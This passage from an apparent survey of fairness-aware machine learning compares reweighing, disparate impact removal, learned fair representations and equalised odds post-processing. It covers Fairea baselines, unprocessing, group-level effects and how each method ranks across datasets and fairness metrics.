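One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. Model B dominates model C because it is more accurate and has a smaller gap, so someone who cares only about these two measures has no reason to choose C. No model in the table dominates the original, B or D, so those three make up the Pareto frontier.

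Choosing among them depends on how much accuracy one would give up for a smaller gap. Someone willing to give up half a point of accuracy for each point the gap shrinks would pick B. Someone willing to give up only a quarter of a point would keep the original, and someone willing to give up a full point would pick D. *Metrics and methods for a systematic comparison of fairness-aware machine learning algorithms* (2020) proposes a measure called fair efficiency, which combines accuracy and fairness into one number and aims to remove the effect of the decision threshold. A single number makes ranking easy, but the formula has to fix how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap, and users may disagree with that value.

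A place on the frontier is weak evidence that a method is good, because it depends on which other methods are in the comparison. If nobody had trained B, C would be on the frontier too, but it would still be a poor choice. Tossing a fair coin for each person to decide whether to use the original or D gives an accuracy of 0.815 and a gap of at most 0.12, which beats C on both measures.

### Fairea

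*Fairea* (Hort, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar kind of mixing to set a minimum standard. It starts from the original model's predictions and replaces a random 10% of them with the majority label, which on Adult is a low income. It repeats this with 20%, 30% and so on up to 100%, which produces the always-no classifier. Plotting accuracy against the fairness gap at each step and joining the points gives the baseline. Chen and colleagues trained each original model 50 times, repeated the replacement 50 times at every step, and averaged the results.

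For accuracy, the baseline is a straight line apart from random noise. Suppose the original has accuracy $a$ and gap $G$, the base rate is $b$, and the majority label is the unfavourable one. After replacing a share $m$ of the predictions, the expected values are

$$\text{gap} = (1-m)\,G \qquad \text{accuracy} = (1-m)\,a + m\,(1-b)$$

The gap shrinks because the rate of favourable predictions, the true positive rate and the false positive rate all fall by the same factor in every group. For the original model in the table, the line runs from an accuracy of 0.85 at a gap of 0.20 to an accuracy of 0.75 at a gap of zero.

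An intervention then falls into one of five regions:

| Region | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Higher than the original | Smaller |
| Good trade-off | Lower, but above the line | Smaller |
| Poor trade-off | Lower, and below the line | Smaller |
| Inverted trade-off | Higher than the original | Larger |
| Lose-lose | Lower than the original | Larger |

At a gap of 0.10, the line is at an accuracy of 0.80, so B, with 0.82, is a good trade-off. C is a poor one because its accuracy is 0.81, while random replacement would reach the same gap of 0.14 with an accuracy of 0.82. D's accuracy is one percentage point above the line.

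Fairea also scores good trade-offs by the area between the model's point and the line. A vertical and a horizontal segment from B to the line form a triangle with sides of 0.02 and 0.04 and an area of 0.0004. D's triangle has an area of 0.0001. B's lead in accuracy over the line is twice D's, but its score is four times as high, so a method's best results weigh heavily in its average score.

Collapsed models score well on fairness metrics alone but gain nothing under this standard, because a classifier that always predicts "no" sits at the end of the line and encloses no area. The paper's code repository, maxhort's *Fairea*, also includes versions that replace predictions with random labels or the opposite label instead of the majority label. With a base rate of 25%, those lines would end at accuracies of 0.50 and 0.25, so the majority label sets the hardest standard of the three.

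Even so, Hort and colleagues tested 12 methods and found poor results in 49% of cases. In 15% of cases the trade-off was worse than the baseline, and in 34% accuracy fell while the gap grew. Beating the baseline means only that a method does better than discarding predictions at random.

Fairea does not work for the error rate difference, because the always-no classifier at the end of its baseline has unequal error rates, 31% for men and 11% for women on Adult. When Chen and colleagues drew the baseline for a logistic regression on Adult, replacing more predictions lowered accuracy and widened the error rate difference, so the baseline no longer represented trading accuracy for fairness. They excluded the metric from this part of their study, which left 15 of their 20 pairs of fairness and performance metrics.

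Performance metrics that cover a single label have a similar problem. Replacing predictions with "no" increases the number of people correctly classified as "no", so a metric that covers only that label improves as the fairness gap shrinks. Chen and colleagues therefore used only metrics that cover both labels, such as accuracy and balanced accuracy.

### Unequal base models and unequal strictness

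Fairea compares each intervention with its own original model. Published studies often compare interventions directly with each other, and Cruz and Hardt found two errors in how researchers had compared post-processing with other interventions.

One error is to compare fairness methods that use different base models. Suppose a new method built on boosted trees is three points more accurate than a post-processed logistic regression. The trees might have been three points more accurate without any intervention, in which case the difference in accuracy comes from the base models rather than the fairness methods.

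The other error is to hold the methods to different standards. Researchers usually apply post-processing so that it equalises error rates exactly, whereas most other methods leave some gap. In the worked example for equalised odds, exact equality lowered accuracy from 82.5% to about 80.8%. If the rates may differ by up to 0.05, and the groups are the same size, the most accurate solution leaves group B alone and changes one in six of group A's yes predictions to no. Group A's false and true positive rates become 0.083 and 0.50, against 0.05 and 0.45 for group B, and overall accuracy is 81.9%. Comparing the exact version with a method that leaves a gap of 0.05 would therefore understate post-processing's accuracy by about one point.

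Cruz and Hardt's remedy for unequal strictness is relaxed post-processing. The user sets a limit $r$, and for any two groups $s$ and $t$ the corrected classifier must satisfy

$$\left|P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=s, Y=y) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=t, Y=y)\right| \leq r$$

for both true labels $y$. The gap is thus the larger of the differences in true and false positive rates, not their average. Finding the most accurate solution is still a linear program. It chooses a point for each group from the error rates which that group's scores can reach, and keeps those points within $r$ of each other in both directions. A little slack can also remove the need for random decisions. In one of their examples, exact equality required randomising some predictions, but a limit of 0.05 did not.

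"Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness" introduced "unprocessing" to compare methods whose base models differ. Unprocessing keeps the scores of a model trained with a fairness method and chooses a new threshold for each group to maximise accuracy, with no limit on the fairness gap between groups. The result shows how accurate the model's scores would be without the fairness requirement. One can then post-process the same scores to any chosen gap and compare the outcome with the original fairness method. Since both versions use the same scores, neither benefits from a better base model.

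### Eleven thousand models

Cruz and Hardt then ran a large comparison using four ordinary learning algorithms (boosted trees, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression) and five fairness methods. Two of the fairness methods, AIF360's version of learned fair representations and the correlation remover, change the data before training. The other three work during training. The workable combinations, plus the four ordinary algorithms on their own, came to 20 algorithms.

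They trained each algorithm 50 times per task, each time with a new random draw of its hyperparameters, the settings a user fixes before training, such as the number of trees. This produced 1,000 models for each of 11 tasks. Five tasks used the census data that Ding and colleagues built to replace Adult, with four racial groups, and five used the same data with only white and Black people. The last used the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey to predict who uses medical services heavily.

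For each task, they unprocessed all 1,000 models on validation data and picked the most accurate one, ignoring fairness. They post-processed that model at every limit in steps of 0.01 and measured the results on test data. In all 11 tasks, the resulting curve matched or dominated every other model, within 95% confidence intervals. This would follow from the near-optimality theorem for post-processing if boosted trees produce scores close to the ideal ones.

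The learned fair representations method reached small gaps but lost a lot of accuracy. On the census tasks with four groups, none of its models came close to the best methods' combination of high accuracy and small gaps. Neither did any model based on logistic regression, with or without a fairness method, which shows how much the choice of base model matters.

On three of the five census tasks with four groups, the most accurate model combined boosted trees with a fairness method. This was the correlation remover on two tasks and a training method called grid search on the third. Fairness methods can therefore still be useful, but in these cases they helped by producing better scores, to which Cruz and Hardt then applied group thresholds. They suggest that extra computation may partly explain the better scores. Some of the training methods took ten to a hundred times as long as the base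 model, while solving the linear program for post-processing usually took a few seconds.

The 50 draws per algorithm make the comparison fairer to the alternatives to post-processing. *Different Horses for Different Courses* argues that interventions are so sensitive to hyperparameters, seeds and the choice of features that a comparison at one setting can unfairly favour some of them. Post-processing has no hyperparameters, so default settings don't put it at a disadvantage.

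However, some of the 11 tasks are weak tests. With two racial groups, the most accurate model already had a gap below 0.01 on the tasks about employment and moving house, so there was almost nothing to correct. The medical survey has 49,075 records, about as many as Adult. It had the widest confidence intervals, which make it easier for a curve to "match" its rivals. Cruz and Hardt note that scores learned from smaller datasets may also be further from the ideal. The result is therefore least certain for data of Adult's size, and Cruz and Hardt did not test UCI Adult or Bank Marketing.

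Cruz and Hardt also left out reweighing and disparate impact removal, and measured fairness only by the gap in error rates. A method aimed at parity could therefore rank below others in their comparison and still be the best way to achieve parity. Their post-processing sets thresholds on scores, while the AIF360 version that Chen and colleagues tested uses only yes-or-no predictions, so its results could be much worse than the ones Cruz and Hardt report.

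### Gains and losses by group

Accuracy and a fairness gap do not show who gains and who loses. A gap of 0.20 can close because women receive favourable predictions more often, men receive them less often, or both groups receive them less often and men lose more. Philosophers and computer scientists call the last case levelling down, and earlier studies found it in image and text classifiers.

*Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested eight interventions on five tabular datasets, including Adult and Bank Marketing, with four base models and 20 random splits. Treating each protected attribute separately gave 32 tasks. Of the four methods compared here, the study covers only reweighing and equalised odds post-processing. The table shows their average effects over the 32 tasks.

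| | No intervention | Reweighing | Equalised odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable predictions, privileged | 48.9% | 44.6% | 46.5% |
| Favourable predictions, unprivileged | 34.8% | 38.5% | 39.2% |
| True positive rate, privileged | 70.4% | 64.6% | 66.0% |
| True positive rate, unprivileged | 60.5% | 66.1% | 63.1% |
| False positive rate, privileged | 33.4% | 29.1% | 32.3% |
| False positive rate, unprivileged | 22.9% | 26.7% | 28.7% |

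Both methods brought the groups' shares of favourable predictions closer together by lowering the privileged group's share and raising the unprivileged group's. Reweighing significantly lowered the privileged group's share in 22 of the 32 tasks and raised the unprivileged group's in 21, and it never significantly changed either share in the opposite direction. Equalised odds post-processing lowered the privileged group's share in 17 tasks and raised the unprivileged group's in 22.

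Chen, Li and colleagues call this a zero-sum trade-off, but the term is loose because the gains and losses do not cancel out. Under equalised odds post-processing, the privileged group's true positive rate fell by 4.3 points, while the unprivileged group's rose by only 2.5 (the rounded figures in the table give slightly larger changes). Much of the unprivileged group's gain in favourable predictions came from its false positive rate, which rose by almost six points. Whether that counts as a gain depends on how the predictions are used. A person who gets a loan by mistake, for example, may be glad of it or may default.

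The Bank Marketing results are hard to see in these totals. Younger clients subscribe more often, so reweighing should lower their predicted subscription rate. However, the unprivileged group's predicted rate did not fall significantly in any of the 32 tasks, including the four that use Bank Marketing. Each test set has so few young clients that a real decrease may have been too small to detect.

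Results were more mixed when groups were defined by two attributes at once, such as white men and non-white women. Across 12 such tasks, reweighing raised the share of favourable predictions for the least favoured group in six and lowered it in none. For the second least favoured group, it raised the share in three tasks and lowered it in three.

Chen, Li and colleagues tried to avoid losses for the privileged group by applying an intervention only to the unprivileged group. They used MirrorFair, a recent method outside the four, and kept the original predictions for the privileged group. Compared with ordinary MirrorFair, this gave the privileged group favourable predictions more often in 19 of the 32 tasks. The unprivileged group's share of favourable predictions stayed the same in 31 tasks, and accuracy was similar in 28. The parity gap was worse in 16 tasks and better in one.

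They describe this as an improvement for one group without harming another. But the total share of favourable predictions rose by 3.3 percentage points on average, compared with 2.3 for ordinary MirrorFair, and the lender or employer has to fund the extra loans or jobs. An employer with a fixed number of posts cannot use this solution, because every additional post for one group would come from the other.

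### Reordering within groups

An intervention can also change which members of a group receive the favourable prediction. *Reranking Individuals* (Goethals, Favier and Calders, 2024) measured this for learned fair representations, disparate impact removal and equalised odds post-processing, but not for reweighing. The experiments used a small neural network as the base model, AIF360's default settings, and five datasets, which included Adult but not Bank Marketing.

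Their measure of reordering is Kendall's rank correlation. For every pair of people, it checks whether two models put them in the same order:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A value of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relation and −1 means reversed rankings. The table gives the results on Adult and includes AUROC, which measures how accurately each model ranks people.

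| | Original | Learned representations | Disparate impact removal | Equalised odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted high earners | 24.7% | 0.5% | 17.4% | 15.1% |
| Accuracy | 0.806 | 0.766 | 0.825 | 0.770 |
| Rank correlation, women | 1 | 0.002 | 0.726 | 1 |
| Rank correlation, men | 1 | 0.034 | 0.761 | 1 |
| AUROC, women | 0.811 | 0.501 | 0.824 | 0.811 |
| AUROC, men | 0.826 | 0.508 | 0.835 | 0.826 |

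Learned fair representations ranked people in an essentially random order within each sex. Its AUROC over both sexes together was 0.623. A score that ranked every man above every woman, and was otherwise random, would reach about 0.62 on Adult because most high earners are men. The scores therefore seem to have contained little information except sex, which the method is supposed to hide. The parity gap was still only 0.005 because the model predicted a high income for almost nobody. These results come from one default setting, and tuning might have avoided the problem.

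Disparate impact removal moderately changed how the model ranked people and made the ranking slightly more accurate for both sexes. Feldman and colleagues designed the repair to preserve the order of people within a group on each feature, but a model retrained on the repaired features can still rank them differently.

The correlation of 1 for equalised odds post-processing is misleading. The method leaves the scores unchanged, but as Goethals and colleagues point out, its random changes to predictions can favour a woman with a low score over one with a high score. Their fairness figures for the method look odd, since the gap in true positive rates on Adult rose from 0.139 to 0.283, although the correction should close it. The rank correlations do not depend on that figure.

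The first row of the table raises another problem for comparisons. Across all the methods in the study, the share of people predicted to be high earners on Adult ranged from 0.5% to 39.3%, while 23.9% actually had a high income. An organisation usually has a rough number of places to fill, so it would move the threshold before using any of these models, which would change their accuracy and fairness. Goethals and colleagues recommend first comparing how well the scores rank people within each group, then choosing thresholds to meet a fairness target. Unprocessing is also a way to judge the scores separately from the thresholds.

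Goethals and colleagues prove that whether reordering is a defect depends on where the bias lies. In their example, education determines what people deserve to earn, and discrimination lowers every woman's score by 10%. The women are still in the right order, so a threshold 10% lower for women corrects the decisions completely, and reordering can only do harm. If discrimination affected some women, such as mothers, more than others, the order among women would also be wrong, and a good intervention would have to change it. The proof assumes that the original score is the best possible one for the biased data.

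If there is no bias within the groups, this argument supports group thresholds, as does Cruz and Hardt's experiment. Goethals and colleagues accept that group thresholds sometimes cannot be used, because the law forbids different treatment or because nobody knows a new applicant's group. They think pre-processing or changing the training may then be the better choice, even if it ranks people less accurately. Of the four methods, reweighing suits that situation best because it needs the protected attribute only in training, but it is the only one whose effect on the ranking within groups they did not measure.

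## How the four methods rank on Adult, Bank Marketing and other datasets

The ranking of the four methods varies by dataset and, on Adult, also by protected attribute. The fullest evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who ran all four methods on both datasets. In *Do the Machine Learning Models on a Crowd Sourced Platform Exhibit Bias?*, Biswas and Rajan (2020) applied three of the methods to models shared on the data science competition website Kaggle. In *Debiasing classifiers*, Agrawal, Bischl and colleagues (2020) tested two of the four on nine datasets. Simson and colleagues used far more data but left out reweighing, and Moldovan used neither Adult nor Bank Marketing.

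| | Reweighing | Disparate impact removal | Learned representations | Equalised odds | Adult | Bank Marketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | yes | yes | yes | yes | sex, race | age |
| Biswas and Rajan | yes | yes | no | yes | race | age |
| Agrawal and colleagues | yes | no | no | yes | sex | unclear |
| Simson and colleagues | no | yes | yes | unclear | yes | four versions |
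| Moldovan | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |

### The best trade-off on each task

Chen and colleagues compared 17 interventions, 15 from AIF360 and two from software engineering research. Three of the AIF360 methods can target different metrics, and each version counts as a separate intervention. The five datasets have one or two protected attributes each, which makes eight tasks. On each task, the researchers trained seven base models: logistic regression, a support vector machine, a random forest and four neural networks. They used 50 random 70/30 splits for each task and base model, so most interventions ran 2,800 times.

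They scored the results with Fairea, which checks whether an intervention does better than randomly replacing the original model's predictions. Each task has 105 comparisons, one for each combination of seven base models and 15 pairs of a fairness metric and a performance metric. For each comparison, they averaged each method's 50 runs and noted which method had the best trade-off. The table gives the share of comparisons in which each of the four methods came first. The last column adds up the shares of all the interventions in the study.

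| Task | Commoner label | Reweighing | Disparate impact removal | Learned representations | Equalised odds | All methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 75.2% | 0% | 11% | 0% | 13% | 121% |
| Adult, race | 75.2% | 7% | 46% | 0% | 4% | 141% |
| Bank Marketing, age | 87.3% | 43% | 0% | 3% | 15% | 195% |
| COMPAS, sex | 54.5% | 4% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 168% |
| COMPAS, race | 54.5% | 13% | 34% | 8% | 0% | 297% |
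| German Credit, sex | 70.0% | 0% | 32% | 34% | 0% | 402% |
| German Credit, age | 70.0% | 28% | 34% | 34% | 0% | 328% |
| Medical survey, race | 82.8% | 9% | 14% | 0% | 0% | 224% |
| All eight tasks | | 13% | 27% | 10% | 4% | |

The shares add up to more than 100% because methods can tie for first place. Fairea measures an area only for good trade-offs, so methods that beat the original model on both accuracy and fairness count as equally good. On German Credit with sex as the protected attribute, an average of four methods tied for first place, so a 34% share there means less than it would on Adult, where ties were rarer.

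On Adult with sex as the protected attribute, equalised odds post-processing came first in 13% of comparisons and disparate impact removal in 11%, a difference of two comparisons out of 105. With race, disparate impact removal came first almost half the time. On Bank Marketing it never came first, and reweighing led the four methods with 43%. A method outside the four, a version of calibrated equalised odds that tries to equalise false negative rates, came first in 57% of comparisons on Bank Marketing, 3% on Adult with sex and none on the other six tasks.

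Counting first places is a crude measure, because a method that came second out of 17 every time would score 0%. The two zeros on Adult with sex therefore don't show that reweighing and learned fair representations perform equally well. The 105 comparisons also overlap heavily. Each base model supplies 15 of them, or 14%, so almost all of the 15% for equalised odds post-processing on Bank Marketing could have come from one base model. The four neural networks, which all have five small hidden layers, supply 60 of the 105. Results also varied by base model. Over all tasks and methods, 39% of the runs with logistic regression were good trade-offs, compared with 27% with random forests.

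Group sizes may explain part of the contrast on Bank Marketing. If Chen and colleagues used AIF360's earlier age cutoff of 25, reweighing barely affects the 97% of clients aged 25 or over, whereas disparate impact removal alters their features to match those of the other 3%. But this can't be the whole explanation, because non-white people make up only 14% of Adult, where disparate impact removal had one of its best results.

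### Often good, seldom best

Reweighing looks much stronger when judged by acceptable results instead of first places. It had the best trade-off in only 13% of comparisons, but 77% of its runs reached Fairea's good or win-win regions (50% good and 27% win-win), the largest share for any of the 17 interventions. Both performance and fairness got worse in 12% of its runs, compared with 25% for all the interventions together.

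These figures are compatible because they are based on different standards. A run counts towards the 77% if it does better than random replacement. To come first, a method's average result has to beat 16 other methods on a score that favours closing a large part of the gap. Reweighing tends to leave the part of a gap that comes from features such as occupation, so it can be reliably useful without being the best. The 77% probably matters more to someone who must pick a method in advance, while first places matter more to someone who can try every method on their own data.

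Chen and colleagues also ranked the interventions by accuracy alone within each of the 56 combinations of task and base model, then averaged the ranks. Disparate impact removal has an average rank of 3, reweighing 4, equalised odds post-processing 9 and learned fair representations 14. They round the averages to whole numbers, so the first two could be nearly tied. The order is the same for balanced accuracy, which they call macro-recall, with average ranks of 6, 7, 9 and 16. None of these ranks measure fairness, and an intervention that left every prediction unchanged would rank very well.

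Learned fair representations significantly improved fairness in 71% of cases, more than any other intervention, but it also had the worst record on performance, which it significantly lowered by a large margin in 89% of cases. Reweighing lowered performance by a large margin in only 10%. The results for learned fair representations are what one would expect from the nearly collapsed models that Goethals and colleagues and Moldovan found.

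### Class imbalance

Chen and colleagues attribute the differences between datasets to class imbalance, which is how much more common one label is than the other. Across all the interventions, trade-offs were best on COMPAS, the most balanced dataset, and worst on Bank Marketing, the least balanced. They write that the more common label makes up 82.8% of Bank Marketing, but their table of datasets lists 82.8% for the medical survey and 87.3% for Bank Marketing. The table's figure agrees with the 12.7% of subscribers in the complete rows. Bank Marketing is the least balanced dataset with either figure, so the error doesn't affect their argument.

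Other results in the same study count against label imbalance as the explanation. A dataset has the same labels whichever protected attribute one chooses, so imbalance cannot explain differences between attributes. On Adult, 15% of runs were poor trade-offs with sex and 8% with race, and disparate impact removal had 11% of first places with sex and 46% with race. On German Credit, reweighing had 0% of first places with sex and 28% with age. Imbalance may still explain some of the variation between datasets, but there are only five, and they also differ in size, subject and which group has the higher base rate.

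Imbalance also affects the Fairea test, because its baseline ends at the accuracy of always predicting the more common label. On Adult that is 75.2%, so for a classifier with 85% accuracy, halving the gap by random replacement lowers accuracy by 4.9 percentage points. On Bank Marketing, a classifier with 90% accuracy is only 2.7 points better than always predicting "no", so halving the gap this way lowers accuracy by less than 1.4 points. An intervention that halves the gap and lowers accuracy by two points is therefore a good trade-off on Adult but a poor one on Bank Marketing. With balanced accuracy, the baseline ends at 0.5 on every dataset, so this problem affects only some of the metric pairs.

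### Models from Kaggle

Biswas and Rajan studied models that people had built for their own purposes, taking eight of the most popular Kaggle solutions for each of five datasets. Each solution needed at least five votes and an accuracy of at least 65%. They applied seven AIF360 interventions, which did not include learned fair representations, to each of the 40 models and averaged the results of ten runs with random 70/30 splits. On both Adult and Bank Marketing, seven of the eight models were decision trees or combinations of trees, compared with one of the seven models that Chen and colleagues used.

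For each model, Biswas and Rajan rank the seven interventions by how much bias they removed. The average ranks for each dataset follow, where 1 is the best possible and 7 the worst.

| | Reweighing | Disparate impact removal | Equalised odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, race | 1.8 | 5.3 | 7.0 |
| Bank Marketing, age | 2.4 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| German Credit, sex | 2.3 | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| Home Credit, sex | 4.6 | 5.1 | 3.1 |
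| Titanic, sex | 4.1 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| All 40 models | 3.0 | 4.6 | 5.2 |

Reweighing reduced bias in all 16 models, eight on Adult and eight on Bank Marketing. Disparate impact removal reduced it in two of the Adult models and seven of the Bank Marketing models, and equalised odds post-processing in one of the 16. On Home Credit, which concerns loan applicants, and on the Titanic passenger list, equalised odds post-processing ranks first of the three.

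Biswas and Rajan suggest that post-processing works best on heavily biased models. Among the ten most biased models, equalised odds post-processing had an average rank of 2.8 and reweighing 4.5. Among the ten least biased, the ranks were 5.8 and 2.1. The Titanic models had parity differences of around −0.7, compared with about −0.1 for race on Adult. The idea also fits Chen and colleagues' results on Adult. Equalised odds post-processing came first more often with sex than with race, and Biswas and Rajan measured much more bias by sex. However, Biswas and Rajan publish ranks on Adult only for race, so their own data can't confirm the idea there.

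The Home Credit figures need particular caution. One model has a reported parity difference of 0.999 and an average odds difference of 0.005, which can't both be correct. A parity difference near 1 means that almost everyone in one group gets the favourable prediction and almost nobody in the other does, so the groups' true and false positive rates must also differ by about that much.

The measure of bias puts equalised odds post-processing at a disadvantage. Biswas and Rajan add up the absolute values of seven metrics, one of which is the logarithm of the disparate impact ratio. For the logistic regression on Adult, that metric contributes 0.654 of the 1.149 total. The ranks therefore depend mostly on parity, which the method isn't designed to achieve.

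The rankings also don't account for accuracy. On the same logistic regression, reject option classification ranked first. This post-processing method changes the predictions closest to the threshold in favour of the unprivileged group. It cut accuracy from 0.845 to 0.261, which is barely better than predicting a high income for everyone. Reweighing ranked second on that model. On the five Adult and Bank Marketing models where it ranked first, it never lowered accuracy by more than 0.002.

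Equalised odds post-processing ranked first for one Bank Marketing model, a support vector machine, but this too looks like a collapse. The F1 score, which combines the true positive rate with the share of favourable predictions that are right, fell from 0.175 to 0.002, so the corrected model found almost no subscribers. Its accuracy of 0.873 exactly matches that of always predicting "no" on the complete rows. The method's linear program probably produced a solution that rejects everyone because there are so few subscribers.

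Biswas and Rajan rank reweighing first on Bank Marketing among the methods both studies tested, and so do Chen and colleagues. They disagree on Adult when race is the protected attribute, where Chen and colleagues found disparate impact removal best far more often than reweighing. The base models may be one reason, since trees can recover a person's group from combinations of repaired features. The scoring may be another, because Chen and colleagues reward methods for keeping accuracy, which disparate impact removal does well.

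### Random forests on nine datasets

Agrawal and colleagues tested reweighing, equalised odds post-processing and their own method, NLinProg, which corrects predictions for any chosen combination of fairness metrics. They trained random forests with default settings on nine datasets and repeated ten-fold cross-validation ten times, giving 100 splits per dataset. They implemented the methods themselves and report the same behaviour with AIF360.

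None of the three methods reliably made the models fairer. Accuracy usually fell, and fairness could improve on one split and get worse on another split of the same data. On Adult, no method came close to removing all the unfairness. Most of the results appear as scatter plots without ranks, so they don't show whether reweighing or equalised odds post-processing is better on either dataset.

The choice of metrics also makes this a hard test. On Adult, Agrawal and colleagues measured predictive parity, which holds when a prediction of high income is right equally often for men and women. On Bank Marketing, they measured the false omission rate, the share of "no" predictions that are wrong. Reweighing is designed to improve demographic parity and the other method to improve equalised odds, so neither was designed to improve the metrics measured. Agrawal and colleagues also list gender as the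 protected attribute for Bank Marketing, which has no gender column, so it is unclear which clients they compared.

A more useful finding for practice is that, in 12 of the 27 combinations of dataset and method, applying the method at some partial strength gave fairer predictions on test data than applying it at full strength. Partial reweighing takes a weighted average of each original weight and 1, so at half strength a high-earning woman in Adult would have a weight of about 1.63 instead of 2.25. Partial equalised odds post-processing changes predictions with a smaller probability. A follow-up with logistic regression on Adult was less encouraging, because increasing the strength of reweighing hardly changed accuracy or predictive parity, and increasing the strength of equalised odds post-processing made both worse.

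Agrawal and colleagues explain the scatter with a formula for the variance of a model's measured loss, which combines its errors with its fairness gap. The formula has a term for each group that is inversely proportional to the group's share of the data. About a third of the people in Adult are women, and about 3% of the clients in Bank Marketing are under 25. All else equal, the term for the young clients would be about 11 times as large as the term for women, which corresponds to a standard deviation 3.3 times as large. Rankings should therefore be less stable on Bank Marketing than on Adult.

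### FairGround

Simson and colleagues built FairGround to test how much results depend on the choice of data. Its 44 datasets range from 118 rows to more than 3.2 million. They are not all distinct, since four are versions of Bank Marketing, four are versions of German Credit, and ten are the five folktables tasks in two sizes each. Combining the datasets with their protected attributes, including some pairs such as age and marital status, gives 136 scenarios. Simson and colleagues ran seven interventions and an ordinary logistic regression on each scenario with five seeds, for a total of 5,440 models.

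The seven interventions include disparate impact removal and learned fair representations, but may not include equalised odds post-processing. The main text describes the only post-processing method as group-specific thresholds and credits Hardt and colleagues, but a table in the appendix calls it "CalibratedEqOdds", which is AIF360's name for a different method. The name of the study's "equalized odds difference" metric is also misleading, because the formula compares only true positive rates, which measures equal opportunity.

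Learned fair representations tended to rank well, as did two methods that work during training, grid search and adversarial debiasing. But every method's rank varied widely, and none was consistently the best. This is probably partly because many interventions changed the scores by 0.01 or less compared with the ordinary logistic regression. If one method narrows a gap by 0.006 and another by 0.004, the first ranks higher, although the difference hardly matters.

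Learned fair representations ranks well in Simson and colleagues' results, which seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' finding that it was best in only 10% of comparisons. The difference may arise because Simson and colleagues compare each metric with the ordinary model's value and have no baseline like Fairea's, so a method can rank well on fairness after losing most of its accuracy.

To learn which datasets suit which methods, Simson and colleagues recorded traits of each scenario, such as its size, base rates and missing values. For each intervention, they trained a random forest to predict from these traits how much the intervention would change a score. The most important trait on average for predicting changes in the true positive rate gap was how accurately the other columns predict the protected attribute, which mattered for all seven interventions. The difference in base rates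 was critical for some interventions and negligible for others. For adversarial debiasing, the shares of binary and integer columns mattered more.

It makes sense that the predictability of the group matters for disparate impact removal and learned fair representations, since both are designed to hide group membership. But a trait's importance shows that it helps the forecast, not whether a high value makes an intervention work better or worse. So a practitioner can't yet use the results to choose a method for a dataset like Adult.

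Simson and colleagues also looked for datasets on which the interventions behave differently. They correlated the interventions' score changes between scenarios, then repeatedly added the scenario with the lowest average correlation with those already chosen. They could add 22 scenarios, each from a different dataset, before the average reached zero. So an intervention that does relatively well on one of these datasets tends to do no better than usual, or worse, on the others. Chance may exaggerate this effect, because picking the lowest of many uncertain correlations favours noisy data, and the second dataset they picked has only 303 rows.

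Two versions of the data that many papers would call "Bank Marketing" gave very different results in this exercise. In a collection of 32 openly licensed datasets, the 10% sample of the older file, with groups defined by age and marital status, was among the first five picked, while the full older file, with groups defined by age alone, was picked last.

FairGround leaves out reweighing, so evidence about that method on other data comes from smaller studies. Moldovan found that reweighing improved most of the fairness metrics on German Credit and the Romanian consumer loans, with little effect on balanced accuracy. The other two pre-processing methods did not achieve this on the Romanian loans. The tests used logistic regression and split age at 25, as some Bank Marketing studies do, but on the loans the younger group was less likely to have the favourable label.

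## Whether rankings agree across fairness metrics

Most of the rankings above combine several fairness metrics. Biswas and Rajan add up seven, and Chen and colleagues count first places across three. Two studies seem to disagree about how much the choice of metric matters. Friedler and colleagues found that many fairness measures are correlated, and they advise against introducing a new one unless it behaves fundamentally differently from existing ones. Chen and colleagues found that the order of the interventions depends on the metric.

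### Ranks by metric

Chen and colleagues averaged the 17 interventions' ranks on each fairness metric, as they did for accuracy. A rank of 1 is the fairest.

| | Statistical parity | Average odds | Equal opportunity | Error rate difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned representations | 2 | 2 | 3 | 15 |
| Reweighing | 5 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Equalised odds | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Disparate impact removal | 8 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

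Learned fair representations has the best average of all 17 interventions on parity, odds and opportunity, but the worst on the error rate difference. None of the other three methods changes rank by more than two places between metrics.

Whether reweighing or equalised odds post-processing ranks higher depends on the metric, as expected from their designs. Reweighing, which makes group and label independent in the training data, ranks one place higher on parity. Equalised odds post-processing ranks one place higher on average odds and two places higher on equal opportunity. The average ranks are rounded to whole numbers, so a one-place lead could reflect a very small difference. Disparate impact removal is also designed to improve parity but ranks last of the four methods on it, perhaps because it repairs each feature separately and leaves joint patterns among features in place.

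The metric a method is tuned to only roughly predicts how well the method ranks on that metric. AIF360 offers three versions of reject option classification, each tuned to a different metric. The version tuned to parity has an average rank of 4 on parity, compared with 10 and 11 for the others. But it ranks slightly better on average odds (7) than the version tuned to average odds (8).

### Correlations between changes

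Chen and colleagues also measured how much each metric changed in 938 combinations of intervention, task and base model. They compared the changes using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the changes in two metrics rank the combinations in the same order and −1 if the orders are reversed. The last column of the table shows how many of the 56 combinations of task and base model had a significant correlation with the same sign as the overall one.

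| Metrics compared | Overall correlation | Same pattern, out of 56 |
|---|---|---|
| Average odds and equal opportunity | 0.91 | 56 |
| Parity and average odds | 0.87 | 55 |
| Parity and equal opportunity | 0.69 | 34 |
| Parity and error rate difference | −0.15 | 10 |
| Average odds and error rate difference | −0.22 | 8 |
| Equal opportunity and error rate difference | −0.26 | 16 |

The highest correlation is partly due to how the metrics are defined, because the average odds difference is the average of two gaps, one of which is the gap in true positive rates.

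The overall correlations may overstate the agreement on any one dataset. Models that start with large gaps have more room for reductions on every metric, so some of the correlation reflects differences between tasks. Within a single task and base model, parity and equal opportunity agreed significantly in only 34 of 56 cases. However, each case compares only 16 or 17 interventions, so a correlation must reach about 0.5 to be significant, and some of the other 22 cases may show moderate agreement.

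The error rate difference has only weak negative correlations with the other metrics. It was also the hardest to improve, as interventions significantly reduced it in 24% of the 938 combinations, compared with 50% to 59% for the other three. A good rank on this metric may therefore often mean that a method did little harm. For example, one version of calibrated equalised odds ranks 14 or 15 on the other three metrics but ties for the best average on this one.

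### Why the error rate difference stands apart

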